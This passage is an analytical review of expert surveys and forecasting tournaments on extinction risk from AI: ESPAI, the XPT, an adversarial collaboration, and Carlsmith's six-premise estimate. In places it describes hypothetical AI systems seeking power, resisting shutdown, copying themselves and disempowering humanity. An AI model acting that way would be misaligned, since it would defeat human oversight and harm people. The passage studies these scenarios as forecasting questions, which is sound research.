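The survey's questions about dates show most clearly how much an AI researcher's answer can depend on wording. AI Impacts asks in two ways when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible. Half the respondents receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say in how many years the chance will reach each one. The other half receive three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and give the probability for each. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves.

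The two versions of the question measure the same belief. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years should answer "20 years" when given the probability and "50%" when given the period. But in 2023, respondents given probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, while those given periods put it 34 years away. Since respondents were randomly assigned to a version, the format caused the difference. Respondents given periods also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 waves.

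Grace and colleagues don't know which question format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The combined forecast reaches 50% in 2047, a date that depends partly on that weighting. Anchoring, the pull of numbers a person has just seen, may contribute to the difference between the formats. A list that runs from 10 to 40 years could lead respondents to think the event is decades away.

The gap is even larger when AI Impacts asks about occupations instead of tasks. It defines the "full automation of labour" as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In every wave, researchers put full automation decades later than high-level machine intelligence, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The table shows when the average forecast reaches 50%.

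| Wave | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

This comparison is less controlled than the one between probabilities and periods, because the two sets of questions differ in more than one word. Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents in the other group first estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated, and only then estimate a date for full automation. Thinking about hard cases may lead them to give later dates. Some may also be estimating when employers will replace people, although the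 question asks only what is feasible. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

These effects concern dates, so they don't show how far the extinction figures would move under a similar change. But they show that people with technical training can give very different answers to logically equivalent questions. Grace and colleagues accept this as evidence against the accuracy of any single figure in the survey. Testing whether a researcher who writes "5%" means a much smaller chance would require a different kind of experiment.

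### Who doesn't answer

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts reached in 2023 didn't take part in its survey, and neither did about 90% of those it reached in 2024. The results would suffer from non-response bias if these researchers' opinions differed from those of the respondents. Critics suspect that researchers who worry about AI were more likely to answer, which would make researchers as a whole look more worried than they are.

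In a forum discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated how much the results could be skewed if worried researchers were more likely to respond. About 40% of respondents gave extinction or something similarly bad a probability of at least 10%. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, the true share would be about 20%. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried. If 30% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others reply, the survey receives 60 worried answers and 80 others, so 43% of its respondents are worried.

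The same ratio of response rates could change the 2024 median by a factor of ten. About a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less. If researchers with that view were a third as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up half of those invited, and the true median would be about 1% instead of 10%. That would require response rates of about 5% among them and 15% among the rest. Neither rate would look unusual for an online survey, so ruling this out would take evidence about whether opinions on extinction affect who replies.

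Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the effect is probably small. Her first point is that the extinction questions are not driving sceptics away partway through. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even if the people who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had all been the least worried, the median would still have been 5%.

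Recipients might still decide not to start the survey. Grace points out that the invitation doesn't mention risk and that only about 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any. Those people see at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Some recipients may recognise AI Impacts and guess what is coming. Grace doubts that this matters much, partly because in 2022 she sent invitations with different logos, including those of AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. She varied the logos to get more replies, and the response rate before reminders was about 8–9% for each.

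Grace says that this was not a careful experiment. Comparing response rates could also miss a bias, because a logo could attract some worried researchers and put off the same number of sceptics. The 2016 wave is better evidence because AI Impacts was almost unknown at the time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) still reports a median of 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes in that wave, the same as in 2023.

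Grace also looked at the respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, meaning that they had at most discussed the subject a few times. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People with so little interest in a subject are unlikely to take a 15-minute survey because of it, so enthusiasts alone can't account for the 5%.

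This is good evidence against the claim that worried people produced the median, but it does little to rule out bias from the absence of researchers who have thought about extinction from AI, consider it nonsense and delete the invitation. It also makes the 5% less convincing as expert opinion. If people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everyone else, 5% may be what researchers tend to write when they have no firm view.

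Respondents who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" had a somewhat higher median, at 9%. Grace and colleagues note that thinking about a problem may improve a person's estimate, but that people may also think about a problem because they already worry about it. Their preprint also reports that 71% of this group gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%. That figure is probably a mistake, because another table in the preprint gives the group's median for those outcomes as 5%.

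There is almost no direct evidence from people who declined to take part. In 2024, AI Impacts included a link where they could give their reasons, but only 12 of the many thousands who didn't take part used it. Two of the 12 mentioned harm they feared from this kind of research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from systemic problems.

Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues were able to check some characteristics of non-respondents, and they report in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded at similar rates. Women replied about two-thirds as often as the average researcher and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about one in ten of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, and their median for extinction was 10%, compared with 5% for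 those who had studied in Europe or North America. Including more of them would have raised the overall figures. These checks are reassuring about gender and region, but they don't show whether researchers' opinions about AI affected who replied.

Selection also happens before survey invitations go out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This could push risk estimates in either direction, because a person who expects AI to become very powerful may expect great benefits, great danger or both.

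Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected to the questions, which he thought reflected the viewpoint of people already worried about existential risk. Grace's *FAQ* answers this type of criticism by describing the question order. Half of the respondents rated everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction, and the direct extinction questions came at the end.

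The results give Dietterich's objection mixed support. The question that asks people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist produced a lower mean than the three questions without that assumption, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the figures. But all four questions mention extinction, so none of them can show whether researchers would have brought it up themselves.

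### What researchers name as concerns, and what they know about AI safety

In a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, AI researchers described their concerns in their own words, and few named existential risk. This need not contradict ESPAI, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still mention misinformation first. As with the polls in which the public named causes of extinction, the share of people who mention a risk is not an estimate of its probability.

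The two findings can both be true because many researchers seem to think that there is a real chance of disaster but that most public worry about AI is mistaken. In the 2023 ESPAI, 86% of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. About 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

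The phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" may explain more of the difference. AI Impacts says it is unclear how much of the probability its respondents put on literal extinction, and some respondents mentioned other outcomes in written comments. A researcher who expects humans to survive but lose control of their future could answer 10% in ESPAI and not mention extinction to O'Donovan and colleagues.

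AI Impacts considers its own survey, the 2023 ESPAI, more reliable than the one by O'Donovan and colleagues. By its account, the latter had 53% more respondents but a response rate of only 4%, apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys and didn't report any attempt to measure non-response bias. AI Impacts is judging its own work, but a 4% response rate is at least as good a reason to doubt a survey's figures as ESPAI's 15%.

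In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed AI experts to find out why their views on existential risk differ so much. He found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. An expert in building AI systems may therefore not be an expert in how those systems could cause a catastrophe.

Reading more about safety might make some sceptical researchers worry more, but people who find the danger implausible also have less reason to read about it. The ESPAI results suggest that familiarity explains only part of the disagreement. In 2023 the median was 9% among those who had thought a lot and 5% among those who had thought little, whereas the middle half of all answers to the general extinction question spanned 19 percentage points.

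### People who work on AI risk

Researchers have also surveyed people who work on AI risk. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, 59 attendees gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. That is two and a half times the latest ESPAI median for a similar outcome with no deadline.

One would expect a higher figure from this group, because someone who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 will usually choose to work on something else and is unlikely to be invited to such a summit. The 25% could still be right, since the attendees may also know more about the subject than most AI researchers do. But the survey can't separate the effect of their knowledge from that of the beliefs that led them into the field. With only 59 respondents, a slightly different guest list could also have changed the median.

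*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 study from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, surveyed a broader group of 272 experts, including AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions. The team invited 826 people from its own database and through other participants' recommendations, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. About 109 others (40% of the panel) apparently came through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Nobody knows how many people saw the form or heard about the study, so the response rate for this group can't be calculated.

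The panel estimated a more than 10% chance of catastrophe within five years for 18 of 24 AI risks, but a financial loss of a little over $100 billion could count as a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina cost more than that in 2005. The team also described levels of damage to infrastructure and of less tangible harm, such as to rights and democracy. An expert could reasonably put the chance of a $100 billion loss from AI-assisted cyberattacks at 15% and the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000. The summit attendees estimated only the far rarer type of event, so the two sets of figures can't show which group is more pessimistic.

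The low threshold is easy to miss in news coverage. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade, then presents the MIT study as a less alarming estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. NDTV does state the threshold, but the two 10% figures refer to events of very different sizes. The single figure also misrepresents the study, because the experts gave more than 10% to each of 18 risks. If the risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. They are not independent, since one event could involve several of them, so the actual chance could be much lower, though not lower than that of the most likely single risk.

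Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a survey in which the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI will cause extinction, or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk between 60% and 80%. Others called it low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group declined to give a figure, saying that too little is known to make an estimate.

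When a survey asks for a percentage, people in that last group can either skip the question, which leaves them out of the median, or write a number they don't believe, which counts as much as anyone else's. The results of small surveys like this one also depend heavily on whom the organisers happen to contact. The three professors with the highest estimates work at the same university and made up 6% of the respondents.

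## Forecasting tournaments and structured debates

The AI researchers in ESPAI and the attendees of the 2026 summit answered different questions in different years, so it is unclear how much of the gap between their medians comes from differences between the two groups. A forecasting tournament makes this easier to judge because every group answers the same questions at the same time. The groups can also argue with each other, which should shrink any gap caused only by missing information. The gap between groups barely shrank in the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk.

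### How the XPT worked

The XPT began in June 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT. For each risk, only people who specialised in it count as domain experts, which left about 30 for AI and 13 for nuclear weapons.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes a forecasting tournament with four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers after a discussion. In the third stage, each group of superforecasters merged with a group of experts for a second debate, after which participants could revise again. Finally, everyone saw the other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. Participants typically spent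 dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. A future in which billions of people survive but AI systems permanently control them meets neither definition, though it would count as "disempowerment" in ESPAI. So the XPT's figures should be somewhat lower than ESPAI's even if the same people answered both.

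Tournaments usually reward accuracy, which is difficult when the outcome is 78 years away. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that feedback on existential risk is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find. The XPT's organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions resolving by 2030, and separate prizes for well-argued explanations. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and a metaprediction of what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and the most accurate metapredictions earned the highest scores.

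For example, a participant might put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and guess that the median expert would say 4%. Only the 4% would be scored, by how close it was to the experts' actual median. The method therefore rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, and it can identify good long-run forecasters only if people with that knowledge also judge the risk itself well. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports some evidence that people with high reciprocal scores are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they are more accurate about 2100.

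### What the two groups forecast

The table gives the medians from the final stage, as Hadshar reports them for AI and the Forecasting Research Institute for nuclear weapons.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from AI | Domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
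| Extinction from AI | Domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | Domain experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | Domain experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |

The median forecasts for extinction from any cause by 2100 were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. These figures are easy to confuse with those for AI alone. Even Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, recalled the AI figures as 1% and 6% in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

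The two groups' forecasts for extinction from AI are closer, in relative terms, for later dates. The experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. This suggests that the groups disagree about when AI could become dangerous as well as whether it will. But the superforecasters' median for 2030 is one in a million, and few people can reliably tell a chance of that size from one in 100,000, so the ratio for 2030 is much less trustworthy than the ratio for 2100.

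Each team wrote down the main arguments its members had made. Members with low forecasts doubted that any mechanism could kill everyone, because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would gain little by hunting them down, and humans would defend themselves. They also expected governments and companies to keep AI away from critical systems. Members with high forecasts replied that people would hand over control because doing so would be efficient, that an AI might act first to prevent its shutdown, and that it might need to succeed only once.

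Superforecasters might also have given low figures because they didn't expect very powerful AI soon enough to cause extinction by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, meaning AI that can cheaply replace all human labour or that transforms the world as much as that would. The median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among AI experts. The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' fell from about nine to six, so most of the relative gap remained even when both groups assumed AGI. The comparison is slightly inexact because the later question asked about human extinction without specifying that AI had to cause it.

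The disagreement had less effect on how participants would allocate resources. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster who thinks extinction from AI is unlikely can still believe that too few people are working to prevent it.

### Why months of argument changed so little

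By the end of the XPT, neither superforecasters nor experts had persuaded the other group to change its forecasts much. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Some participants also complained that the debate had been spread too thinly.

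In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject, AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. They also recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI risk, all domain experts found through the effective altruism movement and the staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy.

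The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. The main question was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

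The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Debate explains only part of these small changes. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first, Alexander's, was that people hadn't engaged properly with the other side. They found moderate evidence against it, because members of each group could summarise the other group's arguments well. Karger said in the interview that he knew of no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not. But the organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so we can learn little from the result about how someone without a settled opinion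 would respond to the same arguments.

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, there should be good "cruxes", questions about the near future whose answers would change people's minds. To show how to measure a crux, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a concerned participant who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a certain event happening by 2030 at 20%. The participant's estimate of catastrophe will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these two figures average 25%, as they must if the participant is consistent, because anyone who expects their estimate to fall on average should already have lowered it. A question is informative if the two possible estimates are far apart and neither answer is nearly certain. At least half of each group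 had a question about as informative as this example or, for sceptics, a comparable one.

However, the answer to a question can inform both sides without bringing them together. One of the questions expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers paired each sceptic with each concerned participant and calculated how much they could expect the answer to narrow the pair's disagreement. In the median pair, the expected narrowing was from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or roughly 5%.

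The reduction is small partly because the sceptics gave the event only about a 1% chance, so they didn't expect to change their minds. According to Karger, if the event did happen, their estimate of existential catastrophe would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. That would still be far below the concerned group's estimate.

The two sides also cared about different questions. The concerned group would learn most from progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while new lethal technologies and actual cases of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways would tell the sceptics most. The near-term economic effects of AI, which come up often in public debate, would barely change either group's views. This evidence suggests that most of the disagreement will remain after 2030, though someone may yet find a question that would narrow it more.

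The third explanation, that the groups differed about the more distant future, held up better. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. But they disagreed about what would follow. When asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic answered 2450.

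The sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Their figures for existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 150. Some of this agreement comes from the longer period, but the thousand-year question also covered milder events, including a halving of the population and a large fall in well-being. A sceptic who expects AI to cause a large fall in well-being in 2600 would count as agreeing with a concerned participant who expects it to kill everyone in 2050.

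Rosenberg and colleagues also found support for a fourth explanation, a difference in general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that large mammals went extinct on most continents after humans arrived, and they feared that an AI more intelligent than us would cause our extinction too. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

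Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about that last difference. One suggested that it might have nothing to do with temperament, because a person who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if this one doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't strong enough. The reply has some merit, but it holds only if people with good records on ordinary questions are also good judges of this argument, which is disputed.

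Participants said they would learn a great deal from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030, which suggests that social ties matter. This may be sensible, since peers who change their minds have probably seen new evidence. But it may also lead members of a group to wait for each other to change their minds first.

### Who was more accurate in the short run

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports results for 38 short-run XPT questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts scored almost equally well. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose score was 1.82 standard deviations below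 the median participant's, or at about the third percentile.

This equality hides large errors in particular fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the groups had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. The first three are standard tests for language models, and the fourth is when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

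| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the progress, superforecasters by more. The four outcomes aren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected and that could alone explain all four. It is therefore fairer to count them as one important test, which favours the AI experts' forecasts by a factor of two to four. If the outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, calculated by dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the results.

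In climate technology, by contrast, superforecasters were more accurate than domain experts. Superforecasters had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts had expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their more accurate AI forecasts may partly reflect a general tendency to expect progress in their own field.

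Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict easily. The median of all participants' forecasts improved on the typical individual by about one standard deviation and may have slightly outperformed the no-change rule, but it didn't outperform the trend rule.

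The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to believe, but all the correlations between participants' accuracy and their level of concern about 2100 were close to zero. This is weak evidence that the long-run views are equally credible, because everyone scored about the same on the 38 short-run questions, which makes them a poor way to tell good forecasters from bad ones. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

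### Superforecasters or domain experts?

Policy conclusions can depend on which group's forecasts are used. Clancy used the XPT's forecasts about engineered diseases to ask whether society should speed up science, which improves health and incomes but could also help someone build a biological weapon. He estimated that the experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk 140 times the risk implied by the superforecasters' forecasts. In one version of his model, a person who accepts the experts' figures and values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want science to go faster. A person who accepts the superforecasters' figures would have to value the future enormously more to reach the same conclusion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' figures.

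One argument for trusting superforecasters over domain experts is that they have made many forecasts that others could check, while most experts have not. They also have less reason to find a risk large, since they didn't build a career on it. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a central concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers advertised for participants on the movement's forum, in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. Knowledge of AI may also be only part of what the question requires, because extinction would depend on how governments and armies responded, which is closer to what superforecasters usually forecast. Finally, the experts who best predicted other people's answers gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, against 3% for all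 AI experts, but that lower median comes from only five people. Superforecasters did better than experts on this test, called reciprocal scoring, but only because they were better at predicting one another, which may just mean that they knew each other well.

One argument for trusting domain experts is that superforecasters earned their records mostly on political and economic questions with plenty of precedents. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that their skill carries over to technical fields, distant dates or unprecedented events. In AI, the evidence so far is against them. In addition to the four XPT questions, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which people forecast the scores of AI systems on standard tests. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the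 widest margins. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating it. Expecting little change works well on most short-run questions, as the success of the no-change rule shows, but it would fail when a catastrophe came. The experts' career choices don't discredit them either, since knowing about a danger can lead people to work on it, just as worrying about it can.

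Faster progress in AI doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also expected powerful AI this century, but many of them thought the danger was centuries away. A group that has repeatedly underestimated the speed of AI should be less confident in that timing. Neither the XPT's short-run questions nor Steinhardt's contests tested the sceptics' separate doubt that an AI could kill everyone.

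### How the size of a nuclear disaster changes the forecast

Forecasts of nuclear risk depend heavily on how the event is defined. XPT participants forecast three sizes of nuclear disaster by 2030, the smallest of which was a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people in a single event.

| Disaster by 2030 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio of experts to superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
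| More than 1,000 deaths | 4% | 4.5% | 1.1 |
| More than 10% of humanity dead | 0.5% | 1% | 2 |
| Extinction | 0.001% | 0.02% | 20 |

Depending on the question, the table shows nuclear experts and superforecasters agreeing or differing by a factor of 20. Only four nuclear experts answered the first question, so the close match there could be luck, but the pattern is the same by 2100, when the experts' figure is twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about seven times as high for extinction.

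The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Nuclear winter is the cooling that could ruin harvests if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. Some participants thought that a war between India and Pakistan might cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough idea of how often it expected a nuclear catastrophe to end in extinction. For 2100, the result is about 2% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. For AI, the figures are 18% and 25%, which are proportionally much closer, so the disagreement about AI is mainly about whether a catastrophe will happen at all.

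Participants also disagreed about which base rate to start from in a nuclear forecast. Most said that nuclear catastrophe had a base rate of zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer than 10% of humanity. Others counted the bombings as one or two hostile uses in 77 years, which would imply roughly a 10% or 19% chance, respectively, of another use by 2030. Still others treated the Second World War as an exception and returned to zero. Those who started from zero needed another method, and a few used the rule of three. Under this rule, if something hasn't happened in 77 years, its yearly probability is unlikely to be above 3/77, or about 4%. One team wrote that the choice of base rate alone could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more.

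The Forecasting Research Institute later worked with the Open Nuclear Network, an organisation that works to reduce the risk of nuclear conflict, on a study of nuclear experts. That study defined a catastrophe as more than 10 million deaths by 2045. The XPT's threshold was 10% of humanity, or about 800 million deaths, and its last deadline was 2100. The later study's lower threshold makes a catastrophe more likely, but its earlier deadline makes one less likely, so comparing its figures with the XPT's 4% and 8% can't show which group was more worried.

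The XPT's other answers allow a rough check. Any disaster that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so a consistent forecaster must consider a death toll of at least 10 million at least as likely by the same date. Interpolating between the XPT's medians for 2030 and 2050 gives a probability of about 1.5% for superforecasters and 2.8% for domain experts that a catastrophe killing 800 million people would happen by 2045. Those are the lowest answers to the later study's question that are compatible with the XPT's forecasts. The highest come from the XPT's question about 1,000 deaths. If that risk continued at the same yearly rate after 2030, it would reach about 11% for superforecasters and 12% for experts by 2045.

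An expert median between about 3% and 12% in the later study would therefore be compatible with the XPT, even though much of that range is below the XPT's 8% for a far larger disaster. A superforecaster median below about 1.5% would conflict with it, unless the respondents were a less worried group or had changed their minds since 2022. The compatible range is wide because the XPT had no question about disasters that kill between 1,000 and 800 million people, as most imaginable nuclear wars would.

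## Estimates built from a chain of steps

XPT participants forecast both nuclear catastrophe and extinction, which showed roughly where superforecasters and experts diverged. A forecaster can show more of the reasoning by giving a probability for each step toward the outcome and multiplying them, instead of giving a single figure.

The multiplication works only if each probability is conditional, meaning that it assumes all the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a famine requires a war and then a failed harvest. A forecaster puts the chance of war at 10% and the chance of a failed harvest at 5% in peacetime but 50% after a war. The chance of both is 10% × 50%, or 5%. Using the peacetime figure would give 0.5%. A perfectly consistent person would get the same answer whether they multiplied the steps or estimated the famine directly, but few people are that consistent, and people have long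 disagreed about which method is less accurate.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses a chain of this kind to estimate the risk from AI. It concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. The worry is that such systems will seek power in ways nobody intended. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true, and all six cover the period up to 2070.

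| Short name | Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures | Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
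| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The chain shows what Carlsmith's 5% depends on. He gives a 20% chance that the premise about incentives is false, mainly because collections of specialised programs might do most of the work without any system that plans for itself. He doubts the fourth premise partly because he expects smaller accidents to come first and give people time to react. Someone who disagrees with him on one of these points can change that number and see how the total changes.

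Carlsmith called the figures unstable, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the premises can produce a shift that large. If the probability of every premise is ten percentage points lower, the product falls to about 1.6%. If each is ten points higher, with the last capped at 100%, the product rises to about 12.7%. Few people could say whether their own belief in a premise is nearer 40% or 50%, yet the low and high products differ by a factor of eight. When Carlsmith tried low and high values he found plausible, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

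### What superforecasters made of the same premises

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review his argument. The superforecasters first worked alone. They then challenged each other on a shared platform, where others joined them, and made their last updates in May 2023. Carlsmith's summary of the exercise gives their final medians.

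| Premise | Superforecasters' median | Product so far, superforecasters | Product so far, Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 90% | 72% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 58% | 42% | 21% |
| High-impact failures | 25% | 10% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 0.2% | 5.1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises. Multiplying the probabilities for the first four premises gives similar results, 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what would follow a trillion dollars' worth of damage. Carlsmith put the chance that things would then get worse until humanity permanently lost power at 40%, while the superforecasters put it at 5%.

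The last premise, that a world run by AI systems would be a catastrophe, also matters. It depends on what those systems would do and on what one values, and Carlsmith regards it as largely a matter of ethics. If the superforecasters had given it his 95%, the product of their probabilities would have been about 0.5%.

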